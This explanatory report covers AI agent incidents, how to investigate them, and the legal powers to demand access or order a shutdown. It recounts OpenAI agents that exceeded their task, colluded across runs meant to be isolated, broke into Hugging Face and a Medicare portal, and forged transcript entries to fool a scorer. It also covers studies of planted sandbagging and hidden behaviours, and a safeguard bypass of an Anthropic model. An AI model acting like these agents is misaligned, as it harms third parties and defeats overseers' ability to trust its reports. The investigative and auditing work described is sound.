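OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate investigation the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and the reasoning they wrote during their runs. They also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers.

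They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. A few coordinated the rest, and one of these sent hundreds of assignments. After the flash crash, the SEC had needed interviews to learn traders' reasons. These agents had written down much of their reasoning as they worked, though it is unclear how far it can be trusted.

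The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, so they worked out how to make a transcript show a command other than the one they had run. The investigators found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. All were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out having missed more skilful forgeries.

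Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, and the three investigators say they could not have done the work in six days without AI help. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It overlooked data, reported differences that did not exist and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

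### Disagreement over motive

In July the agents appeared to have been looking for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would help them pass, and a Hugging Face employee said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues gave a somewhat different explanation, that agents looked for ways to fool the scorer when they were stuck on tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are unintentionally impossible in this way.

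Within hours the agents could produce correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. According to the investigators, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the supposed check worked.

Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task but joined anyway to help the group. At least one refused because it considered the attack malicious. The investigators could not say how the willingness to join had arisen. An OpenAI researcher told them that training had taught agents to cooperate in some situations, which may partly explain it. The agreed scope of the inquiry covered neither training nor whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

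OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. But several people at the company told the investigators that its models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

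### The terms of access

OpenAI invited the investigators and set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. The events in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the quality of the company's response were out of scope. The investigators could ask for data but could not search for it themselves, and they could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

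OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

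Even so, OpenAI was fairly open. It had planned a two-day visit and twice invited the investigators back after they pointed out gaps in the data. But another company could refuse to let anyone in. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and a law requiring companies to grant it after serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has argued a full inquiry should also trace the behaviour back to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

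### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled in parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed.

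The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the intrusion, and neither did OpenAI at the time. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of billions of past agent runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the breach.

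OpenAI waited another four weeks before telling anyone in Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the government received formal notice.

The notice arrived by email at 2:42 am on 10 September, in an inbox for security tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. Its security staff began checking the claim after the weekend, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 pm that day. OpenAI's delay was much longer, but the agency also left the portal open for more than five days after receiving a description of the problem.

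Services Australia had rated the incident "low" in impact, and the news moved slowly through the government. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's digital intelligence agency, heard on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. The institute had existed since early 2026, but Services Australia had not consulted it. An official in the responsible minister's office suggested notifying the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

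Officials also worried about publicity. OpenAI had just disclosed six incidents in other countries, and the minister's staff wondered whether it would announce this one before they did. The head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask the company not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time.

### Responses in Australia and the United States

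The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led an interagency taskforce that included ASD and the AI Safety Institute, according to *OpenAI ajanı devlet portalına girdi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. ASD also helped with a forensic investigation. Albanese wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach and why OpenAI had taken so long to report it.

OpenAI apologised on 29 September. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even if it did not yet have all the facts. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. In September the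 government had identified three sites besides the Medicare portal and described the agents' contact with them as normal.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the taskforce's rapid review but did not release the report or its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider making AI companies report, by a deadline, cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning an AI system doing something its developers or users did not intend. Another is to consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI model.

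The recommendations Australia has accepted are not yet law. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they set no reporting rule or start date. Albanese plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would create a regulator able to penalise AI companies and evaluate their models, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting duty, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

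Whether OpenAI broke an existing law remains unclear. Marles said in September that the incident raised that question. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* later stated that the agent had broken no current law. It also reported that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so neither police nor a court has tested that claim.

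On 30 September, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach earlier that month. Officials in Washington are also drafting reporting protocols.

### Pauses run by the company

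OpenAI decided for itself when to pause its work and when to resume. The first pause, after agents overloaded the server in July, lasted about two days, and agents were back on the internet the day after the tests resumed. On 25 July OpenAI began a much broader pause. It stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, and moved the model's weights into restricted storage. It paused parts of its training again in August and September.

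A company can pause faster than a regulator could order it to, and it knows which machines to switch off. But the July restart shows the weakness of leaving the decision entirely to the company, which restarted the tests before its leaders understood what the agents had been doing. An outsider working there might have asked, but METR and Redwood arrived more than two weeks after the attack had ended. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could give someone the chance to ask before a restart.

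### Delays and the speed of the agents

The agents acted within hours, while the people responsible took much longer to react. More than 50 agents had found the main message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July. Early on the morning of 11 July, one agent found a weakness at Hugging Face. Hundreds of others switched to the attack, and by the afternoon they were running code on its servers. The Medicare agent appears to have broken in within about an hour.

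| Days from the start of the breach until | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| the owner cut off access | 2 | 88 |
| OpenAI recognised what its agents had done | 9 | up to 54 |
| OpenAI told the owner | 9 | 83 |

Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between someone detecting a weakness and someone exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is right, OpenAI's email went unread for longer than an attacker would have needed to exploit a newly detected weakness.

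A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the Medicare delay. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 days, so a deadline that started when OpenAI discovered the breach could have shortened the delay by about a month. Removing the rest would have required OpenAI to check its agents' activity sooner, or Services Australia to detect the intrusion itself. Even an immediate warning would have come too late to stop the agent, but it would have let Services Australia fix the weakness before someone malicious found it.

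### How the breaches differ from an infrastructure takeover

In both breaches, the agents gained access to servers and files but did not control pumps, power lines or anything else that people need hour to hour. Services Australia could switch off the portal with some inconvenience to researchers, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so it could end their runs once it knew it needed to.

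For nine days, Hugging Face could see the damage and protect itself but could not switch off the agents. OpenAI, which could have switched them off, had not connected them with the damage. Even a government official with full legal power to order a shutdown would first have had to find out which company to contact.

Ending the agents' runs also left their work in place. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator control of the server. OpenAI had to rebuild the affected machines and storage, which it could do because a research environment can stand idle for a while. A water utility in the same position would have to run its pumps by hand until it finished rebuilding.

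## What inspectors can learn from source code and from neural networks

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down much of their reasoning, yet the outside investigators who read it could not say how the agents had become willing to attack. Source code sets out every step a conventional program can take, but it can also leave inspectors without an answer. In 2010 NASA engineers spent four months examining the code of a Toyota throttle and still could not rule out that it was making cars speed up by themselves.

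### NASA's study of Toyota's throttle

From the 2002 model year, Toyota's Camry had no mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine and so controls its power. Sensors measured the pedal's position, and a computer moved the valve with a motor. From 2000 to 2010 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, received 9,698 reports of unintended acceleration, 3,054 of them about Toyota vehicles. Congress asked for a study, and in March 2010 NASA began investigating whether the electronics could be the cause.

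NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes the team's access to Toyota's designs and source code as "unrestricted". But to keep the code confidential, the engineers studied it in offices Toyota controlled, on computers Toyota supplied, and agreed to take none of it away. Toyota's staff cooperated and, according to NASA's software appendix, met the team several times a day, flew in specialists and sent new questions to Japan each evening so engineers there could work on them overnight.

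The team concentrated on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry, whose software had more than 280,000 lines (about 296,000 excluding comments, according to a table in the appendix). The comments were in Japanese. Toyota also followed its own coding standard, so the engineers had to write special tools for some checks and do others by hand.

The team ran three programs that scan source code for common mistakes, which produced largely different warnings. For the parts of the software most likely to affect the throttle, they built simplified models and had a computer try every possible order of events. This turned up several potential problems, but all of them depended on delays that the team considered unrealistic, and none could be connected to unintended acceleration. However, the race condition that silenced FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003 had also depended on very unlikely timing.

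NASA found no software defect that would make a car accelerate by itself, but cautioned that its failure to find proof did not rule out the electronics as a cause of the incidents. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, was less careful, saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas" (Work Truck, 2011). The U.S. Department of Transportation's announcement quoted a NASA engineer who claimed only that the team had found "no evidence" of an electronic cause.

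Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a safety-advocacy firm, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

### A longer examination of the same code

In October 2013 an Oklahoma court tried a case about a Toyota crash that had killed one of the car's occupants. The plaintiffs' software expert, Michael Barr, had studied the code with a team of engineers in a secure room in Maryland. This took about 18 months according to the slides for his testimony, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, or more than 20 according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013). The team started from NASA's work and did several things that NASA had not had time for. For example, it reviewed the software on a second chip that monitored the main processor, according to a post by Barr in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update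 on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013).

Barr said that NASA had relied on incorrect information. NASA had heard that the main processor's memory could detect and correct errors, but the memory in the 2005 Camry could not. Toyota had also told NASA that the software used at most 41 percent of the stack, a small working area of memory. Barr calculated 94 percent, before counting functions that call themselves, which can increase stack use further. If the stack overflows, the program overwrites neighbouring data.

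Such an error could stop Task X, Barr's name for the part of the program that calculated how far to open the throttle. Most of the car's safeguards ran in the same task, so they would stop too. In one vehicle test, the car accelerated for 30 seconds after Task X stopped, and no safeguard acted.

Barr concluded that a failure of Task X had more likely than not caused the crash. He told the court he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, because restarting the car erased the evidence. The court ruled against Toyota on 24 October, as Dunn (2013) reported in *Toyota's killer firmware*.

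A software specialist who went through the trial record found Barr's explanation not credible, although carmakers later hired that specialist's company. Much of the dispute is about a safeguard on the monitoring chip that should cut the engine to idle if Task X has stopped and the driver then presses or releases the brake. Barr replied that a driver who was already braking when the task stopped would have to take their foot fully off the brake before the safeguard acted, which few people would do in a runaway car.

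### Why "no cause found" is not "no cause exists"

NASA limited its finding to the tools it had used. The finding also depended on which code NASA had received and whether Toyota's answers were correct. Barr's team had more time and more of the code, and looked for different things.

A review that finds no defect should still lower an inspector's estimate of the chance that one exists, and a better review should lower it more. Suppose a program has a 50 percent chance of containing a dangerous defect, and a review would find such a defect 60 percent of the time. If the review finds nothing, the chance that a defect exists falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29 percent. If the review would find a defect 90 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 9 percent. But nobody knows the detection rate for a new kind of fault. The 2005 Camry's software had 24 tasks that could each be running or stopped,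 giving more than 16 million combinations, not counting differences in the car's speed or the driver's actions.

Even a perfect review of the code could not have explained a particular crash because, as NASA noted, there was no way to recover what the software had been doing beforehand. The main processor could restart in about a tenth of a second, too quickly for a driver to notice, and the car kept no record of the restart. Barr showed that the software could fail in a way that fitted the witnesses' accounts, which was enough for a civil court.

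### Why nobody can read weights as instructions

NASA's engineers could search Toyota's code for every line that changed the throttle and ask the company what a line was for. A neural network also needs some ordinary code, but that code only tells the computer to multiply and add numbers and pass the results to the next layer. The same code can run one model that summarises letters and another that breaks into servers, because the difference in their behaviour comes from their weights.

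Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights. Someone who read one every second would need more than 2,200 years and would learn almost nothing. Each weight is just a number, such as 0.013, with no name or comment to explain it. As in the tank controller, the same weights affect many outputs, and the effect of each depends on the others. Training adjusted all of them together in small steps, so no engineer decided what any one of them should do.

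NASA never found a Toyota that would naturally repeat the fault, but inspectors who have a model's weights and a record of its inputs can run the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. Because language models are partly random, a harmful action may recur in only some of the runs, but inspectors can count how many.

### Four kinds of evidence about a model

The most direct method is to test the model's behaviour. If a model that controls a power grid opens the wrong circuit breaker in one simulated emergency, its owner learns that this can happen, even without knowing why. A test that finds no mistakes is weaker evidence, because a mistake that occurs on average once in a thousand runs has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in a test of a thousand runs. Testing also covers only the situations that someone has thought of.

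Inspectors can establish what a model did from its logs, provided that the model could not alter them. Agents built on language models often also produce written reasoning, which may suggest a motive within minutes. But this reasoning is part of the model's output, so it can leave out what mattered or be false, like the faked entries in the OpenAI agents' transcripts. A valve controller such as the one at Yokkaichi produces only settings, so inspectors have no reasoning to read.

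Inspectors with access to the weights can also examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it calculates on the way from a request to an answer. One tool is a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in these numbers, such as one that appears when the model gives a dishonest answer. A probe may detect something that the model's words do not reveal, but it does not prove that the pattern caused the answer. Researchers can test that through steering, which means strengthening or weakening the pattern to see whether the answer changes. This kind of research is called interpretability.

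The training data may show where a behaviour came from. If a pumping controller lets a tank run low, for example, its engineers might discover that every simulated night in its training was mild, so demand for water never rose before dawn. They would have to retrain a copy of the controller with harsher nights to confirm that this was the cause. Usually only the developer has the data and computers to do this.

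### Experiments with planted behaviours

These methods are hard to judge on real incidents because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. In a well-known game that Anthropic ran in 2025, the teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective that its trainers had planted, and the team that could only talk to the model did not.

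That game contained no harmless models, so it could not show how often auditors would raise a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that included some, led by the UK AI Security Institute. It concerned models that deliberately underperform on tests, which could make them seem less dangerous than they are. The auditors received five models, two of which were underperforming on purpose. After 160 hours of combined work, they had correctly identified one of those two, missed the other, and raised false alarms about all three harmless models.

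The auditors then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They found the underperformer they had missed but still got only two of the five right, which was worse than guessing. The experiment tested one small team of auditors against opponents who were trying to fool them, so it does not give a reliable error rate for audits in general. A fault that nobody had tried to hide might be easier to find.

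*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) is the largest comparison of auditing tools so far. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent then audited each model 16 times with each tool, questioning the model and ending each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any of the ten was right.

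| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper model that starts the target's replies in many ways | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that gives the target many texts to continue | 58.0% |

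The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 percent of its audits of the models trained on documents. The tool helped much less with the models trained on conversations, and that benefit largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

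Tools that produced informative results when the researchers tested them separately often failed to help the agent in a full audit. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent used some tools too little, could not tell useful results from noise, or did not turn a clue into the right guess. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by 2026 standards, and a stronger model might do better.

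### Black-box and white-box access

An inspector with black-box access can send a model requests and see its answers, while one with white-box access can also examine its code or weights. In *AuditBench*, the three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but made little difference on those trained with example conversations.

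This finding is about today's tools and is not a good reason to deny inspectors the weights. In the UK game, auditors detected deliberate underperformance most effectively by briefly training each model on the test in question. A single correct example restored the full ability of every model that had deliberately underperformed. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the auditors still raised false alarms. An outsider could not have trained the models this way through an ordinary chat window.

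White-box access also makes an inspector less dependent on the developer. An inspector who holds a copy of the model can run it on separate computers and be sure it is the version that caused the incident. With only a connection to the developer's servers, the inspector has to trust that the company hasn't changed or replaced the model. NASA had to trust Toyota in a similar way, and Barr later disputed several of the answers Toyota gave.

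The best black-box tools may also require the developer's help. Some of them remove the usual conversation format or write the first words of the model's reply, which companies do not always let customers do.

### How far to trust interpretability and written reasoning

Interpretability appeals to investigators because a model's internal activity may reveal what the model has learned to leave out of its answers. The UK game provides some support for this idea. Probes for deception correctly identified one of the underperforming models on many of the tests, and Taylor and colleagues judged the probes significantly more effective than black-box methods.

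But the probes also reacted to harmless habits, such as frequent use of double negatives, that the opposing team had trained into some of the models. The auditors found the results hard to interpret and could not tell how far to trust them. An official who has to decide within hours whether to shut down a water system needs to know how often a tool raises false alarms, and that rate is not yet known for probes.

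Written reasoning has already helped explain a real incident, the Hugging Face attack. Much of METR and Redwood's account came from the agents' own words. NASA had no comparable record of what Toyota's software had been doing. Ordinary investigators can also read plain-language reasoning without training in neural networks.

Written reasoning may not always reveal a harmful habit, because a model may learn the habit so directly in training that it acts on it without writing anything down. Taylor and colleagues say this was true of their own models, so reading the models' reasoning could not have exposed them. They think future models may be able to decide when to underperform without first reasoning in writing, but they consider this too pessimistic for current models.

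Training may also make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence. If a company penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions something forbidden, the model may learn to stop mentioning it while still doing it. *AuditBench* shows a similar effect in models' answers. Training models not to confess to their hidden behaviours made them confess far less often, but they kept the behaviours.

### What a team could learn in an hour, a week and three months

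Suppose an AI system that runs a regional water network starts closing valves for no obvious reason, and the government sends in a team with full access. The evidence allows only rough estimates of how much the team could find out before it had to make a decision, and they assume that the company cooperates from the start. NASA began work within a week of its first proposal to Toyota, which was quick for an investigation but would be slow in an emergency.

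In an hour, the team could use the logs to establish which valves the system had closed and what readings it had at the time. With a copy of the system and a simulator, the team could check whether the same readings produced the same commands. It could also have an AI agent look for explanations. The agent in *AuditBench* stopped after writing roughly 19,000 words, which probably takes well under an hour, and about a third of the time one of its ten guesses was right. The team could test guesses of that quality, but restarting the network because of them would be reckless.

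The UK auditors had 160 hours, which is one working week for four people. They did badly, but other experts had designed the models to fool them. METR and Redwood's investigators did better in six days at OpenAI because they knew what had happened and had the agents' reasoning. In a week, then, the team could probably put together a reliable timeline and a plausible account of the cause, but it should not expect to know whether the system had other faults.

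With three months, the team could test copies of the system under many thousands of conditions and retrain some copies without the data it suspected. METR thinks it could take weeks or months to trace a behaviour back to particular training runs, so three months may or may not be enough. GE needed eight weeks to reproduce a fault in ordinary code it had written itself, and NASA spent four months on Toyota's code without finding an answer.

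The water network's operators could not wait for any of this, because they would have to decide within the first hour whether to disconnect the system and work the valves by hand.

### Explaining the last action and predicting the next

Investigators may be able to explain what an AI system did without being able to predict what it will do next. If they discover that the AI closed the valves because a faulty sensor reported a burst pipe, they have explained the incident and can prevent an exact repeat by replacing the sensor. But they can't tell from this how the AI would respond to a real burst, or to two faulty sensors at once.

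People can also predict what the AI will do without being able to explain what happens inside its network. If it closes the valves in 400 of 500 simulations with a high pressure reading and in none of 500 with a normal one, the operators know what to avoid. The prediction becomes less reliable as conditions move away from those in the simulations. It may also fail if the system can detect that it is in a simulation. Taylor and colleagues cite research in which advanced language models behaved differently during evaluations.

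Courts, insurers and legislators mostly need an explanation of what happened, because they have to decide who was responsible, while operators who want to restart a plant need to predict what the system will do. In the Toyota case, Barr could show what a Camry would do if Task X stopped, but he could not prove that it had stopped on the day of the crash.

Some safeguards don't depend on inspecting source code or neural networks. NASA pointed out that if pressing the brake always overrides the throttle, the driver can stop the car whether the fault is in the software, the electronics or the pedal. When NASA's study came out, NHTSA said it was considering a rule that would require this override in all passenger vehicles, along with recorders that preserve evidence of what happened before a crash.

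## Legal powers to demand access or order a shutdown

Toyota let NASA's engineers read its source code, and OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to read its agents' transcripts. If a company refuses access, officials need a law that compels it. The European Union, the United States and China all have laws that could apply to an AI system in a power grid or water network, but legislators wrote most of them to deal with unsafe products, cyberattacks or power shortages.

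### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include AI systems intended as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble describes these components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. A program that monitors a water main for dangerous pressure fits that description, but a learned controller that runs the pumps may not, even though its failure could do more harm.

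Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it while it is running. They must be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. But a grid controller can halt safely only if someone or something else keeps supply and demand in balance, and Article 14 does not require the owner to keep a manual fallback.

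Article 73 requires the supplier to report a serious incident to a national market surveillance authority, the kind of regulator that removes unsafe products from sale. The deadline is normally 15 days after the supplier learns of the incident, but only two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" could exclude many failures. Operators restored power within 16 hours of the Iberian blackout in 2025, so a company responsible for a similar failure could argue that it was reversible. Unless the failure had also caused deaths or other serious harm, the company might not have to report it. Until it has informed the authority, a company that does have to report an incident may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

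Article 74 gives the authority full access to the supplier's documentation and training data. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to check whether the system follows the Act, and only after tests and documents have proved insufficient. The article does not mention a neural network's weights. Elsewhere the Act lets independent inspectors examine a trained model's parameters before some products go on sale, but suppliers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance instead. An authority could argue that its general powers over products, which include access to embedded software, also cover weights.

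Article 79 sets out how an authority can restrict or withdraw a system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority first evaluates the system. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. This process may suit a product with a persistent fault, but not a cascade as fast as the one in Spain and Portugal.

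Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts. Most systems in use before the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

The European Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an interface or other technical means, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The EU's voluntary code of practice also gives these developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, according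 to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). None of this applies to a controller trained only to run one chemical plant, because it is not a general-purpose model.

### US emergency orders and reporting laws

No general federal law in the United States allows an official to shut down a dangerous AI system, and the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. Federal officials do have emergency powers over the electricity grid.

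Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary respond to an emergency, such as a shortage of electricity, by ordering companies to generate power, deliver it or connect their equipment. If an order conflicts with environmental law, it expires after 90 days unless the secretary renews it. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the secretary used this power to put an undersea cable between Connecticut and Long Island into service. In 2025 the Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open past its planned closing date, and later renewed the order. Both orders required equipment to run, and the section does not mention software, so a utility could dispute an order to switch its AI off.

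Section 215A comes closer to an emergency power over control systems. If the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can, without notice or a hearing, order any owner, operator or user of critical electricity infrastructure to take whatever emergency measures the secretary considers necessary. The order lasts up to 15 days, and each renewal requires a new written finding from the president. But the emergency has to involve a physical attack, a geomagnetic storm, an electromagnetic pulse or a malicious electronic act. An AI system that fails by itself would not qualify, so officials would need some evidence of an attacker before they could act. Finding that evidence could take time, as it took weeks to find the cause of FirstEnergy's alarm failure. It is also unclear whether a break-in by an AI agent would count as malicious if no person had told it to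 attack.

A 2022 law requires critical infrastructure companies to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the law's deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026. Even once the rule is in effect, the duty may not cover a failure of an AI system that the company installed itself, because the law's definition of an incident refers to harm "without lawful authority".

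California and New York regulate the developers of the most advanced models. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required these developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Zhang and colleagues think that only Congress can generally override such state laws, despite an executive order of December 2025. Neither law creates an emergency power to shut down a model. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it.

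### The export controls on Anthropic

In June 2026 the federal government used export law to get two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, switched off. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had released both on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations.

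Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards and told the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI*.

The next day, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company "until further notice" to have a licence before giving access to either model to anyone abroad or to most foreign nationals in the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality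 in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. But a source familiar with Anthropic said the company had only 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Nolan (2026) reported both accounts in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been hard to reach. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official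 said the company had described him as being at a wellness retreat, and a source close to Anthropic denied that there was one.

Anthropic and the administration also disagreed about the danger. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the weaknesses Fable had found were minor and already known. The model had written exploit code in only one case, and Anthropic later said that all eight other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. An administration official said other models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos. Both claims could be true, since the examples in Amazon's report may have been harmless while officials worried about what else the same technique might unlock.

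On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

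The order's legal basis was shaky. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company, in confidence, that it needs an export licence. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer, not the model's weights or code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the technology. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export. Commerce might answer that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

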